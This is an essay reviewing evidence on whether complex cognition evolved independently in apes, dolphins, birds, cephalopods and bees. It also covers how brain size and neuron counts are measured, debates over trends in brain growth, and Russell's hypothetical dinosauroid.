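In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes a film in which a man sees someone in an ape costume hide a stone in one of two boxes. While the man is away, the costumed character moves the stone and then removes it. An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked when the man came back. Of the 22 apes that looked at either box, 17 looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect to find the stone. The apes may have understood that he had a false belief, or they may have learned that people search where they last saw things. In either case, humans and other apes probably inherited the ability from the same ancestor, so the experiment is not evidence that it evolved more than once.

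Dolphins are better evidence, because the earliest whales did not have especially large brains for their size, so dolphins and primates must have enlarged theirs separately. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007) describes an imitation experiment at a Honolulu laboratory. Two dolphins floated side by side, separated by a partition that let them see each other but not each other's trainers. One dolphin performed an action, and a trainer then signalled the other either to copy it or to do something else. Both dolphins copied familiar and new actions. They also copied people, and one used its tail in place of a human leg. In a separate test, a dolphin copied nine artificial sounds, shifting two of them by exactly an octave.

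Two dolphins have also passed the mirror test, in which an animal uses its reflection to inspect a mark on its body. This result is less impressive than it once seemed. Barton and Barrett (2025) point out in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that some fish can also use their reflections to guide behaviour directed at themselves.

The neuroscientist Paul Manger argued that whales evolved large brains to keep warm in cooling oceans, using extra heat-producing support cells, and that there was no good evidence of complex cognition in whales. Marino and colleagues reply that toothed whales' bodies became smaller as the oceans cooled, even though smaller bodies lose heat faster. The experiments on imitation are a better answer because they show what dolphins can do, regardless of why their brains became large, but these experiments involved very few animals.

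The dolphin neocortex lacks layer IV, which in most land mammals receives much of the input from the senses, so its wiring is probably quite different from ours. But dolphins and primates both inherited their neocortex from an early mammal. Dolphins therefore show that mammals can evolve complex cognition in the sea and without hands, but, like the similarity between thylacine and wolf skulls, they are weak evidence about what would have evolved without mammals.

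### Ravens that seem to plan

In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath of Lund University taught five ravens to open a puzzle box with a particular tool. They took the box away, later let each bird choose between the tool and several useless objects, and returned the box 15 minutes after the choice. The ravens picked the tool and used it in roughly four out of five trials. They did about as well with a token exchangeable for food, and they succeeded in most trials with a 17-hour wait. Ravens do not normally use tools or barter in the wild, so an instinct for hiding food cannot easily explain the results. In an experiment published in 2006, bonobos and orangutans saved tools for up to 14 hours.

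Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected that the ravens had already received food many times for using the tool, and so might have come to prefer it without imagining the future. Johan Lind later simulated an animal that learned only by association, and its choices reproduced the main results. A 2020 experiment with New Caledonian crows tried to test planning more strictly by making the birds choose tools for specific future tasks. Barton and Barrett report that the experimenters and their critics still disagree about what it showed.

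Planning in ravens is therefore unproven, and the same objection applies to some of the evidence from apes. The case for flexible learning is much stronger, because the birds applied what they had learned to problems their ancestors never faced.

Parrots are another example. In 2020 Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor tested six kea, a New Zealand parrot, with two jars of mixed tokens. One colour of token earned food and the other did not. A person took one token from each jar, hid them in separate closed hands, and let the kea choose a hand. The birds favoured the jar with the higher proportion of rewarded tokens, even when both jars held the same number of rewarded tokens. However, parrots and crows are less independent examples than birds and mammals, because they share a much more recent ancestor and the same basic bird brain.

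### Small brains with many neurons

A raven's brain weighs about as much as three sugar cubes. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the neurons in bird brains and found that they are packed much more densely in crows and parrots than in monkeys, which partly explains how such a small brain can support this kind of behaviour. The table compares neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals consists mostly of cortex.

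| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the pallium or cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 1.1 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 1.7 billion |
| Human | About 1,500 g | 16 billion |

The macaw has more forebrain neurons than the macaque, in a brain less than a quarter of the weight. Brain size alone is therefore a poor way to compare birds with mammals.

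Neuron counts also have limits as a measure of cognition. By one estimate, made with a different counting method, the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure in the table. Barton and Barrett compare using these counts to judging engines by their number of cylinders. The number may predict acceleration, but it is little help in understanding how an engine works or what it is for, especially when comparing car engines with aircraft engines.

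Birds also have a region towards the back of the forebrain, the *nidopallium caudolaterale*, that performs some of the functions of our prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal cortex is the area behind the forehead that helps us follow rules and hold things in mind. In 2013 Lena Veit and Andreas Nieder trained crows to choose either a picture that matched the last one or a picture that differed from it, depending on a cue. Some neurons in the crows' *nidopallium caudolaterale* fired according to which rule applied, regardless of the picture. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys behave in much the same way. The two regions lie in different places and grow from different parts of the embryo, which suggests they acquired this role separately.

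### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuit?

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals already had a brain with a pallium, but it is unclear how much of the machinery for complex cognition it had.

Mammals, birds and other reptiles all process what they see and hear through a similar circuit made up of three sets of neurons. The first receives signals from the thalamus, a relay centre deeper in the brain. The second combines the signals, and the third sends the results out of the pallium. In mammals, these sets occupy different layers of the neocortex. Birds have two such circuits, one in a large bulge of tissue called the dorsal ventricular ridge and one above it in the hyperpallium.

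Some biologists think that all these circuits descend from one in the common ancestor. In *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, Suzuki and Hirata (2014) report that the chicken pallium contains types of neuron that use the same genes as particular layers of the mammalian neocortex, which fits this view. Other biologists think the circuits evolved separately, because the main one in birds grows from a different part of the embryonic pallium. In February 2025, *Science* published three studies relevant to the dispute.

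Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared the order in which sensory circuits form in chicks and mice. They injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, then looked at where the marked neurons ended up. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the neurons that receive signals form first, whereas in the mouse cortex they form after some other neurons. The last neurons to form in the mouse cortex combine signals, while the last ones in the corresponding part of the chick's ridge do not join the circuit. The chick's hyperpallium follows a third order. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals evolved their circuits separately.

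The conclusion depends on their assumption that inherited circuits must also develop in the same way. They acknowledge that some biologists would treat cells with the same gene activity as inherited, wherever and whenever they form. To support their assumption, they cite similar work on the cerebellum, where neurons form in much the same order across mammals, birds and reptiles. They also rely on matching the divisions of the embryonic pallium across species. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes a long-standing debate over how many divisions there are and which ones correspond.

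Geckos have an upper circuit that forms in the same order as the mouse neocortex and a lower one that forms like the bird's ridge. The upper pattern might have evolved twice, or the common ancestor might have had it and birds might have changed it later. If birds changed it, less of the mammalian circuit is new to mammals than a comparison with chickens suggests.

*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024) measured gene activity in nearly 92,000 cells from adult chickens and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. The inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less active, matched closely across the species. Many of the excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons, also matched closely in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but those elsewhere had diverged a great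 deal.

Their most surprising result is that some types of neuron in the adult chicken's hyperpallium and nidopallium are more like their counterparts in the other region than like other types in their own. The nidopallium, which makes up most of the ridge, begins in a different part of the embryo from the hyperpallium, and most neurons in the two regions still look different on day 19, shortly before the chick hatches. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that similar functions made the cells alike. If that can happen within one brain, similar cells in a chicken and a mouse do not prove a shared origin.

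One resemblance may nonetheless be inherited. Neurons in the mesopallium, another part of the bird's ridge, resemble some in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. The mouse neurons that best match some of them send signals to the thalamus, while the bird neurons mostly connect areas within the forebrain. Because the two do different jobs, shared function does not easily explain the resemblance. The 2024 preprint called the match a homology, but the version that Zaremba and colleagues published in *Science* more cautiously calls it a resemblance.

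In the third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) compared cell types in humans, mice and chickens by training neural networks to recognise them from enhancers, the DNA switches that turn genes on. They also found that excitatory neurons had diverged more than other cells, and that the mesopallium most resembled the deep cortical layers. But they matched the hyperpallium and nidopallium with the upper cortical layers, where Zaremba and colleagues had found only weak similarities and doubted that these reflected shared ancestry.

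Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) quotes one of the researchers, Marco Grillo, comparing the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison fits well because birds and bats inherited forelimbs from a common ancestor but evolved wings separately. Birds and mammals similarly inherited a pallium, a thalamus and a set of inhibitory neurons, but seem to have evolved much of the rest of the circuitry independently.

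Bird cognition therefore evolved fairly independently of mammal cognition, but not completely. If vertebrates had never evolved, the parts that birds and mammals share would not exist, and we do not know how hard it would be for a similar mind to evolve without them. The three studies also looked at chickens, which have not shown the planning and tool use that researchers report in crows. The studies are good evidence that birds and mammals evolved similar sensory circuits, but they do not explain how crows evolved more flexible behaviour than chickens.

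### Cephalopods

Cephalopods are a stronger test because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived much earlier and had, at most, a simple brain. The closest living relatives of cephalopods include snails and clams.

In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues gave six cuttlefish a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. Each cuttlefish could take a piece of raw prawn at once or wait for a live shrimp, which it preferred. If it took the prawn, the researchers removed the shrimp. The least patient cuttlefish waited up to 50 seconds and the most patient up to 130. When the shrimp would stay out of reach, they usually took the prawn immediately, so they were not just slow to eat. The more patient animals also learned faster in a separate task.

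*Cephalopod Brains* (Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) describes the octopus nervous system. The brain has more than 30 lobes arranged around the gullet. The vertical lobe, which is important for learning and memory, contains over 25 million neurons. That is more than half of the neurons in the upper part of the brain, although the lobe takes up only about 14 per cent of the volume there. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and an arm will continue to explore for a while after amputation. Stimulating the higher movement centres revealed no map of the body like the one in a mammal's brain.

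Some parts of the octopus brain do resemble vertebrate structures. The outer part of the optic lobe looks like the deep retina of a fish, and another lobe has folds that recall the vertebrate cerebellum. Shigeno and colleagues report two explanations for such similarities. Complex brains may have evolved separately in each group, since the less specialised relatives of these animals lack the higher centres. Alternatively, these animals and their simpler relatives may all have inherited some ancient machinery, and the simpler relatives may have lost the structures built with it. Squid and vertebrates both use the gene *Pax-6* to develop the eyes and the front of the brain, but sharing the gene does not mean they inherited the design of either. The large differences between an octopus brain and ours are good evidence that most of the design is new.

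Cephalopods also weaken the popular explanation that intelligence evolves in response to the demands of social life. Dolphins, apes and many crows live long lives in complicated societies, and Marino and colleagues suggest that similar social demands explain the similarities between dolphins and primates. But most cephalopods live alone and die within a few years, and Barton and Barrett cite evidence that the more social cephalopod species do not have larger brains. Complex cognition can apparently evolve without a rich social life, so the conditions for it seem more common than the social explanation implies.

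The evidence about cephalopod cognition is weaker than the evidence about cephalopod brains. Waiting two minutes for a shrimp shows some self-control, but it is much weaker evidence of planning than choosing a tool to use the next day. Mayr's doubts about cephalopods were too strong, but there is clearer evidence that they separately evolved a brain capable of learning than that they separately evolved the ability to plan.

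### Bees and the road to complex brains

Arthropods are as distantly related to us as cephalopods are. A honeybee has only about a million neurons, many of them in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures used for learning. Even so, in 2024 Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues found that bumblebees could learn a difficult two-step task from one another. To reach sugar water, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red one. No bee in the untrained colonies solved the puzzle in up to 24 days. The researchers trained a few bees by temporarily rewarding the first step, then paired each with an untrained partner. Five of the 15 partners learned the whole sequence, though they had never received a reward for the first push.

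Coombs and Trestman, in *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, ask what vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods have in common. They recorded which of 35 traits were present in 17 animal lineages. Six traits of body, senses, brain and movement stood out because they occurred together only in these three groups:

- flexible limbs
- high-resolution eyes
- eyes that can move
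- sense organs that detect rotation in three dimensions
- layered brain structures that process vision
- fast movement

Coombs and Trestman argue that these traits work together. A fast animal with sharp eyes sees a blurred image unless it can sense its own rotation and move its eyes to compensate. Sharp eyes also produce roughly a thousand times as much information as poor ones, and a brain has to sort this information before using it. An animal with these traits can move to get a better view, reach for an object and learn the effects of its actions. On their account, this control of vision and movement was the foundation for more complex cognition.

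The method has an advantage over the usual catalogues of convergence because it also includes lineages that did not evolve complex cognition. If the argument is right, the case for convergence in eyes would also apply to minds. Light and moving prey are common, so the conditions for complex cognition would be common too once animals exist.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because Coombs and Trestman assumed from the start that only these three lineages had complex brains and cognition, then looked for traits that set them apart. With only three such lineages, they cannot tell which of the six traits mattered, or whether the traits helped to cause complex cognition or evolved alongside it. Segmented worms are a useful test because they had all 11 of the traits at the middle level and four of the nine at the most advanced. They may have been partway to the full set, or their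 ancestors may have had more and lost some. Coombs and Trestman also accept that their framework cannot settle whether complex brains arose once, in the common ancestor of all three groups, or several times.

Other researchers challenged both the starting assumption and the conclusions, and some saw a bias towards human standards. In *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, Coombs and Trestman (2025) reply that they define complexity by how a whole system combines its parts, not by its likeness to people. This answers the charge of human bias, but three lineages are a very small sample. They also count vertebrates as a single case, so the separate evolution of complex cognition in crows, dolphins and apes does not raise the total.

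### Are they minds, and are they convergent?

The anthropologist Matthew Cartmill doubts that many of these cases qualify as convergence. In *Convergent?* (2017), he argues that we cannot recognise convergence without knowing how widely a trait occurs and whether the common ancestor had it. Animals that seem to have kept a simple ancestral condition may instead have lost an ability independently.

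Suppose crows and apes have an ability that lizards and mice lack. It might have evolved separately in the crow and ape lineages, or the common ancestor of all four animals might have had it and lizards and mice might each have lost it. Both histories require two changes after that ancestor, so comparing these four animals cannot show which happened. If turtles and opossums also lack the ability, inheritance from the common ancestor requires four losses, while separate evolution still requires only two gains. Testing animals that are not known for intelligence is therefore as important as testing more crows.

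Cartmill also thinks that a mind in the strict sense requires consciousness. He warns that if we define minds by behaviour alone, we may end up talking about the minds of plants and single-celled organisms. He argues that consciousness depends on a large enough centralised brain and probably occurs only in vertebrates. That would remove octopuses and bees from the list and leave only animals that share a basic brain plan with us.

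His warning about loose definitions is fair, but consciousness is much harder to detect than problem solving, and Mayr and Sagan were arguing about what a species could do. When a cuttlefish waits for better food, its behavior is evidence about the evolution of self-control whether or not the animal is conscious.

Barton and Barrett raise a more basic objection. They argue that thinking grows out of the particular ways an animal senses and moves, so it cannot be separated from them and compared. Comparative psychologists often treat thinking instead as a general process that different brains can carry out, with the senses and muscles serving only as input and output. On that view, crows and apes could evolve the same thought processes in different bodies, much as birds and bats evolved flight with different wings.

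They support this with experiments on human babies. In one well-known test, an adult repeatedly hides an object in one place and then, in full view, hides it in another. Young babies often keep reaching for the first place. Changing a baby's posture or adding weights to its arms can change whether it reaches for the right place. If the test measured only the baby's idea of where the object was, these changes should not matter. In another experiment, whether a monkey was fooled by a sleight-of-hand trick depended partly on whether its species had an opposable thumb.

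These results show that the body affects performance, but they don't show that animals lack general abilities. The weights might disrupt a habit of reaching without changing what the baby knows. Barton and Barrett's warning against inferring the same mental process from similar behaviour is better supported, and it also applies to the ravens. They accept that behaviour converges, and that chordates, cephalopods and arthropods independently evolved complex centralised brains along with complex movement. On their view, problem-solving animals may be likely to evolve again, but we have much less reason to expect that they would think as we do.

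### What other animals lack

Some abilities that once seemed unique to humans now seem less so. Whales and dolphins pass on local traditions, including dialects, hunting methods and, in one group of dolphins, the use of sponges to search for prey. Marino and colleagues report that captive dolphins learned to understand artificial languages in which the order of the signs mattered. But people invented and taught those languages, and no other animal is known to produce anything like human language.

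Humans also build on what earlier generations learned, producing things that no individual could have invented alone. The bumblebees did this in a small way when they learned a trick that none of them had discovered unaided. In another study published in 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave chimpanzees a puzzle that none of them solved in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the solution. In both experiments, people had to train the first animal. Human groups make such discoveries without outside help and keep improving what they pass down, which no other species has done on anything like the same scale.

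Barton and Barrett argue that whatever makes humans unusual is probably not what separates one non-human species from another. A raven may think more flexibly than a chicken without being any closer to grammar. If they are right, the repeated evolution of complex cognition is weak evidence of how often the later steps towards technology would follow.

Humans may not have been the only species to take those steps. Neanderthals made complex tools and may have had language. But their ancestors separated from ours well under a million years ago, when both already had large brains and a long tradition of making stone tools, so Neanderthals would not count as an independent origin even if they had language.

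## Were brains bound to grow, and could a dinosaur have become like us?

Living animals can show that large brains evolved in several lineages. Fossils can show when that happened, and whether brains grew throughout the animal kingdom or only in a few branches. Frank Drake based his optimism about intelligence on brain growth being widespread. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) quotes a reply in which Drake argued that brains had grown steadily in all varieties of animals and that even mass extinctions had not set them back. He thought that, given enough time, a planet should evolve many intelligent species, not just one.

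### Measuring a brain against its body

Brains rot, but they leave their shape on the inside of the skull, and palaeontologists estimate a fossil brain's size from a cast of that cavity. Size alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because large animals tend to have large brains. In 1973 Harry Jerison, a specialist in fossil brains, therefore used the *encephalization quotient* (EQ), which is an animal's brain size divided by the size expected for its body mass. For mammals, with both weights in grams, he put the expected size at

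expected brain = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3).

An average living mammal has an EQ of 1, and humans have an EQ of about 7.5.

In *Reconstructions of the Small Cretaceous Theropod Stenonychosaurus inequalis and a Hypothetical Dinosauroid*, Russell and Séguin (1982) applied the formula to a meat-eating dinosaur that lived in Alberta 76 million years ago. If *Stenonychosaurus* weighed 45,000 grams, its expected brain weight is 0.12 × 1,265, or about 152 grams. Its actual brain weighed perhaps 37 grams, so its EQ was 37/152, or 0.24, which means its brain was about a quarter as heavy as that of a typical mammal its size. The fossils also allow for a heavier brain and a lighter body, which would raise the EQ to 0.34.

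EQ works best among close relatives. Between distant groups, it depends on which animals are used to calculate the expected brain size. *Troodon* was a close relative of *Stenonychosaurus*, and many palaeontologists later treated the two as the same animal. *The Endocranial Anatomy of Therizinosauria* lists an EQ for *Troodon* of between 6.89 and 12.53. The figure is so high because it is calculated relative to reptiles, whose brains are much smaller than those of mammals. Comparing it directly with the human EQ of 7.5, which is based on mammals, would wrongly suggest that *Troodon* was our equal.

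Reptile brains may also fill only part of the braincase. *Modified skulls but conservative brains?* gives the large predator *Baryonyx* an EQ of 1.2 on the reptile scale if its brain filled 37 per cent of the braincase, and 1.6 if it filled half.

An animal's EQ can even rise without its brain growing. Mussini (2023) notes in *Children of time* that parrots reached a high EQ partly because their bodies shrank, whereas in crows the brain grew faster than the body. A dwarf elephant that lived on Sicily half a million years ago had an EQ of about 4, similar to a dolphin's. It may have been unusually clever, or its brain may have been unable to shrink as much as its body.

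Finally, EQ does not account for how densely neurons are packed in bird brains. Birds differ even more from reptiles in this respect than from mammals. In TetZoo's *T. rex the Tool Maker*, the palaeontologist Darren Naish compares a mammal, a turtle and a songbird with brains of about the same mass. The mammal has 58.8 million neurons, the turtle 14.3 million and the songbird 164 million.

### Looking back from the end of one branch

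The main evidence for Drake's view is Jerison's graph of relative brain size over the past 200 million years, in which the line leading to humans climbs far above the rest. Lineweaver, an astrophysicist, calls the idea that other animals are evolving in the same direction the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", after the 1968 film in which apes take over after humans nearly destroy themselves.

Lineweaver's main objection is that the human line was bound to rise. Nearly every species has some trait that is more extreme than in its relatives. If we trace that trait back through the species' ancestors, we will almost always find less of it the further back we go. Lineweaver illustrates this with a rough graph of a "nasalization quotient", the length of an animal's nose relative to its body. The line leading to elephants rises sharply, but that doesn't mean animals in general are evolving trunks.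 Humans also have very small brain regions for smell, so the same method would show a trend towards a poor sense of smell.

Jerison's graph also gives some single species their own line, while other lines each stand for thousands of species. Lineweaver argues that if every species had its own line, a few would go up, a few would go down and the vast majority would stay level.

This is a good reason to ignore the line on the graph that leads to us, but the lines for birds, for dolphins, and for hoofed mammals and carnivores also rise after separating from ours. The last common ancestor of birds and humans had an EQ below 0.1, and birds now average about 0.8. Nobody chose these lineages because they led to humans, so hindsight can't explain their rise in the same way.

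Lineweaver attributes these increases to shared inheritance. Dolphins and humans descend from an animal that already had a head, a small brain and a set of genetic "toggle switches" for modifying them, so similar changes were likely. In Powell and Mariscal's terms, the growth of these brains would be a Gouldian repetition. This explanation is plausible for mammals, and it is a good reason not to assume the same trend on other planets. But shared switches explain only how brains could grow, not why they grew in so many of these lineages, since the same switches can presumably also make brains smaller. The explanation is also much weaker for octopuses because, as Mussini points out, their last common ancestor with us may have had no brain.

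Lineweaver adds that if humanlike intelligence were so useful, it should have evolved separately on separate continents. Australia and South America were both isolated for tens of millions of years, and neither produced anything like a human. This is evidence against the idea that such a species was nearly certain to evolve wherever there were mammals, but much weaker evidence against the idea that one was fairly likely. If three isolated continents each had a 30 per cent chance of producing a humanlike species, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of them did. Humans then spread to every habitable continent, which ended the chance for such a species to evolve there in isolation.

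His last argument is that our closest relatives are all on Earth, so if none of them has humanlike intelligence, we should not expect it in aliens, who are not related to us. But kinship poorly predicts which abilities will evolve again. Pterosaurs, the first vertebrates to fly, had no flying relatives, and birds and bats later evolved flight independently.

### Driven and passive trends

The largest brains have become larger over the past 500 million years, which could have happened in two ways. In a *driven* trend, something such as natural selection pushes most lineages in the same direction. In a *passive* trend, lineages are as likely to go down as up, but they start close to a minimum. Brain size cannot fall below zero, so lineages that start with very small brains have room to spread only upwards.

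A coin-tossing game shows how a passive trend works. A thousand players start at the bottom of a staircase. Each goes up a step for heads and down a step for tails, unless already at the bottom. After 100 tosses, the highest player will typically be more than 30 steps up, and after 400 tosses more than 60. The highest position keeps rising even though heads is no more likely than tails, and many players are still near the bottom.

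Biologists can tell a driven trend from a passive one by looking at the whole range of brain sizes instead of only the largest. If the trend is driven, small-brained animals should become scarce, and descendants should usually have larger brains than their ancestors. If it is passive, small brains should remain common, and in lineages well above the minimum size, brains should shrink about as often as they grow.

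Across animals as a whole, the evidence fits a passive trend better. Most species still have small brains or none. In some extinct relatives of elephants, brains became smaller relative to the body. *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing relative of early mammals that lived about 255 million years ago, had three times the EQ of its contemporaries and a structure like a simple neocortex, but its line died out. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) describes the ceratosaurs, a group of predatory dinosaurs that were probably warm-blooded for some 150 million years and still had small, simple brains at the end. Mayr thought that only warm-blooded animals could support real intelligence, but the ceratosaurs suggest that warm blood does not make large brains likely.

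Within some groups, though, evolution does seem to have favoured larger brains. Many separate lineages of mammals evolved them after the dinosaurs died out, which would be a strange coincidence if brains were equally likely to grow or shrink. But the mammals' bodies grew first, and their brains began to grow substantially only about 10 million years after the extinction. That delay is hard to reconcile with Drake's suggestion that mass extinctions favour brainy animals because they cope better with sudden change.

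A simple passive trend also does not easily explain the speed of the increase. In the coin game, a record twice as high takes four times as long to reach, but the record for brains seems to have accelerated. Mussini reproduces a 1983 curve by Dale Russell, who co-wrote the *Stenonychosaurus* study. On that curve, the maximum EQ doubles about every 51 million years.

Mussini's explanation is that the number of animal lineages was growing too. If it grew exponentially, there were ever more chances for one lineage to evolve a brain far above the minimum size. If brain size changes by random percentages and the number of lineages is fixed, the logarithm of the record brain size grows roughly with the square root of time. If the number of lineages instead doubles at regular intervals, the logarithm grows roughly in proportion to time, so the record itself grows exponentially. But palaeontologists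 disagree about whether the number of species increased exponentially or levelled off. Mussini accepts that if it levelled off, the recent burst of brain growth needs a special explanation.

With enough lineages, an outcome can be likely even if nothing drives evolution towards it. Lineweaver could therefore be right that evolution does not push animals towards intelligence, and some lineage could still have been very likely to evolve it.

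### Clever animals are recent

Lineweaver asks who occupied the "intelligence niche" 500 million or 2 billion years ago. He notes that octopuses have been evolving separately from us for about 600 million years without building a radio telescope. Mussini replies that this confuses the age of a lineage with the age of its intelligence, because for most of that time the octopus's ancestors were not clever. He collected evidence on when several groups acquired large brains or the associated abilities.

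| Group | When large brains or complex cognition probably appeared |
|---|---|
| Monkeys and apes | About 25 million years ago at the earliest, for the combination of intelligence, culture and tool use |
| Dolphins and their relatives | A first increase about 35 million years ago and a second 15–20 million years ago |
| Elephants | Increasing from about 30 million years ago, and similar to today's by 8 million |
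| Parrots | Probably 30–40 million years ago |
| Crows | Within about the last 15 million years, the age of their earliest known fossils |
| Octopuses and cuttlefish | Partly in the age of dinosaurs and partly since |

The dates for parrots, crows and cephalopods are inferred from family trees and ways of life, because there are hardly any fossils of their brains. Still, Mussini makes a good case that the animals most likely to lead to a civilization have existed for less than a tenth of the time since the Cambrian. If that is right, hundreds of millions of years without a civilization are much weaker evidence that intelligence is unlikely to evolve than they seem, because no promising candidates existed for nearly all of that time. He also looked for signs that another species might have built a civilization before us, and found no extinct group with the necessary abilities. He concludes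 that humans are probably the first species on Earth to build one but unlikely to be the last.

The dates don't establish Mussini's conclusion that the final stage cannot be very difficult. Mussini reasons that our lineage took less than 10 million years to go from an apelike ancestor to modern humans but, as with hard steps, how quickly one lineage succeeded is poor evidence of how often others would. Dolphins have had large brains for at least 15 million years, longer than our lineage has been separate from the chimpanzees', without evolving humanlike intelligence.

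### The dinosauroid

Russell, a palaeontologist at Canada's national museum of natural sciences in Ottawa, suggested *Stenonychosaurus* as a possible ancestor of a second humanlike species. This slender dinosaur weighed about 40 kilograms and walked on two legs. It had a large brain for a dinosaur, big eyes that faced partly forwards, and a hand whose third finger he thought might press against the other two. Russell and the taxidermist Ron Séguin built a life-size model of what a descendant might have looked like today if its lineage had survived the extinction and its brain had kept growing along the curve of maximum brain size. They called it the *dinosauroid*.

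Other people were imagining clever dinosaurs at about the same time. Naish and Tattersdill (2021), in *Art, Anatomy, and the Stars*, report that Jerison had proposed one based on an ostrich-like dinosaur in a 1978 lecture. They think Russell's correspondence with Sagan and involvement in SETI were probably important influences.

Russell and Séguin started with the brain. They gave the dinosauroid a braincase of 1,100 millilitres, copied from the skull of a small woman. The larger braincase made the face relatively smaller, and they used a chick embryo's head as a guide to its proportions. They replaced the teeth with a horny beak.

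A head like this would be heavy, and *Stenonychosaurus* carried its head in front of its body. Russell and Séguin considered moving more of the body's weight behind the legs and hanging the head from strong ligaments, but they thought balancing the head on a vertical neck would take less energy. They compared this to the way many people find a large load easier to carry on the head than on the back or in the arms.

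Russell and Séguin then assumed that an animal with such a brain would use tools and throw things. A long horizontal body is slow to twist, which makes throwing harder, so they turned the spine upright. An upright animal did not need a long tail for balance. They shortened the foot and laid it flat on the ground, and gave the legs human proportions. Tools made the killing claws on the feet unnecessary. A wide pelvis allowed large-headed young to be born. The model has a navel because they supposed that the young developed with a placenta, as some lizards' do. It has no nipples, since the parents presumably fed their young on regurgitated food.

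The finished dinosauroid stood 1.35 metres tall and would have weighed about 28.5 kilograms. Russell and Séguin calculated its EQ as 7.1, although the weights they give produce a figure closer to 7.9. Some of the increase over *Stenonychosaurus* came from making the body lighter.

Critics have long objected that the dinosauroid looks human because its makers assumed a human body. Some of the resemblance clearly does come from the method, which used humans as the basis for the brain size, the leg proportions and part of the case for upright walking. The model therefore can't be independent evidence that evolution would produce these traits. It also doesn't show that dinosaur brains would have grown, because Russell and Séguin assumed that from the start.

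Russell and Séguin themselves mention another problem with the step from a large brain to an upright body. Our ancestors walked upright before their brains expanded, so the only known case of a large-brained upright animal does not support the idea that a heavy head forces the body upright.

Russell and Séguin asked whether the resemblance might come from an "orthogenetic" bias, a belief that evolution heads in a fixed direction, and answered, "Perhaps." In their defence, they pointed out that *Stenonychosaurus* already shared several features with our ancestors, and that unrelated animals often converge on similar shapes. They also invited colleagues to propose other solutions. In a 1984 letter, Russell went further, suggesting that the human form might be "a target that is easy for natural selection to hit".

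In 1984 the writer McLoughlin published a design for a large-brained dinosaur that kept its long tail and did not look human. TetZoo's *dinosauroid at nearly 40 years old* rejects the premise that the relatives of *Stenonychosaurus* were on their way to becoming humanoids. In the late 2000s the artists C. M. Kosemen and Simon Roy drew on Naish's criticisms to design a range of birdlike dinosauroids, which kept much more of their ancestors' anatomy and were partly inspired by how living birds use tools.

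The birdlike versions have better support, because crows and parrots, which are living dinosaurs, evolved large brains while keeping their beaks and without taking on a human shape. According to Mussini, *Stenonychosaurus* and its relatives had EQs like those of ostriches and chickens, with no sign of a sustained increase before the extinction. The ancestors of crows and parrots took tens of millions of years more to exceed that level. But crows are an imperfect test of Russell's idea, because they have to stay light enough to fly and their hands have become wings. A ground-living dinosaur with free hands might have changed in other ways.

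### How many neurons did *Tyrannosaurus* have?

A more recent dispute concerns real dinosaurs. In a 2023 paper, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated how many forebrain neurons extinct dinosaurs and pterosaurs had. According to TetZoo, she estimated that large predators such as *Tyrannosaurus rex* had more than 2 billion. Popular Science's *T. rex was probably about as intelligent as a crocodile* gives her figure for *T. rex* as over 3 billion, more than a baboon has. She suggested that such animals could have made tools and developed a culture.

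No dinosaur neurons survive, so an estimate like this depends on the brain's size and how densely its neurons were packed. Kai Caspar and colleagues, including Naish, challenged both figures in 2024. They argued that Herculano-Houzel had overestimated the brain's size by assuming that it filled the braincase, and they disputed her assumption that its neurons were packed as densely as a bird's. *T. rex* was more closely related to birds than to crocodiles, but its brain was less birdlike than those of the small dinosaurs closest to birds. Science News Explores' *Just how brainy was a T. rex?* explains that the choice between bird and reptile density greatly affects the estimate, because reptiles have far fewer neurons than birds in the same volume of brain.

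Using their own estimates of brain size, Caspar and colleagues calculated about 1.7 billion neurons at bird densities and 360 million at reptile densities. The first figure is higher than a raven's neuron count, and the second is less than a third of a raven's. They preferred the reptile figure.

Even an exact neuron count would not tell us how clever the animal was. Giraffes have about 1.7 billion cortical neurons and are not known for using tools. Caspar and colleagues (2025) add that body mass explains around 80 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals and about 60 per cent among birds. *T. rex* might therefore have had many neurons simply because of its size. They also withdrew their earlier argument that whales have more cortical neurons than people without being cleverer. A new count from a minke whale suggests that older whale figures, such as the 37 billion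 reported for the pilot whale, may have been far too high.

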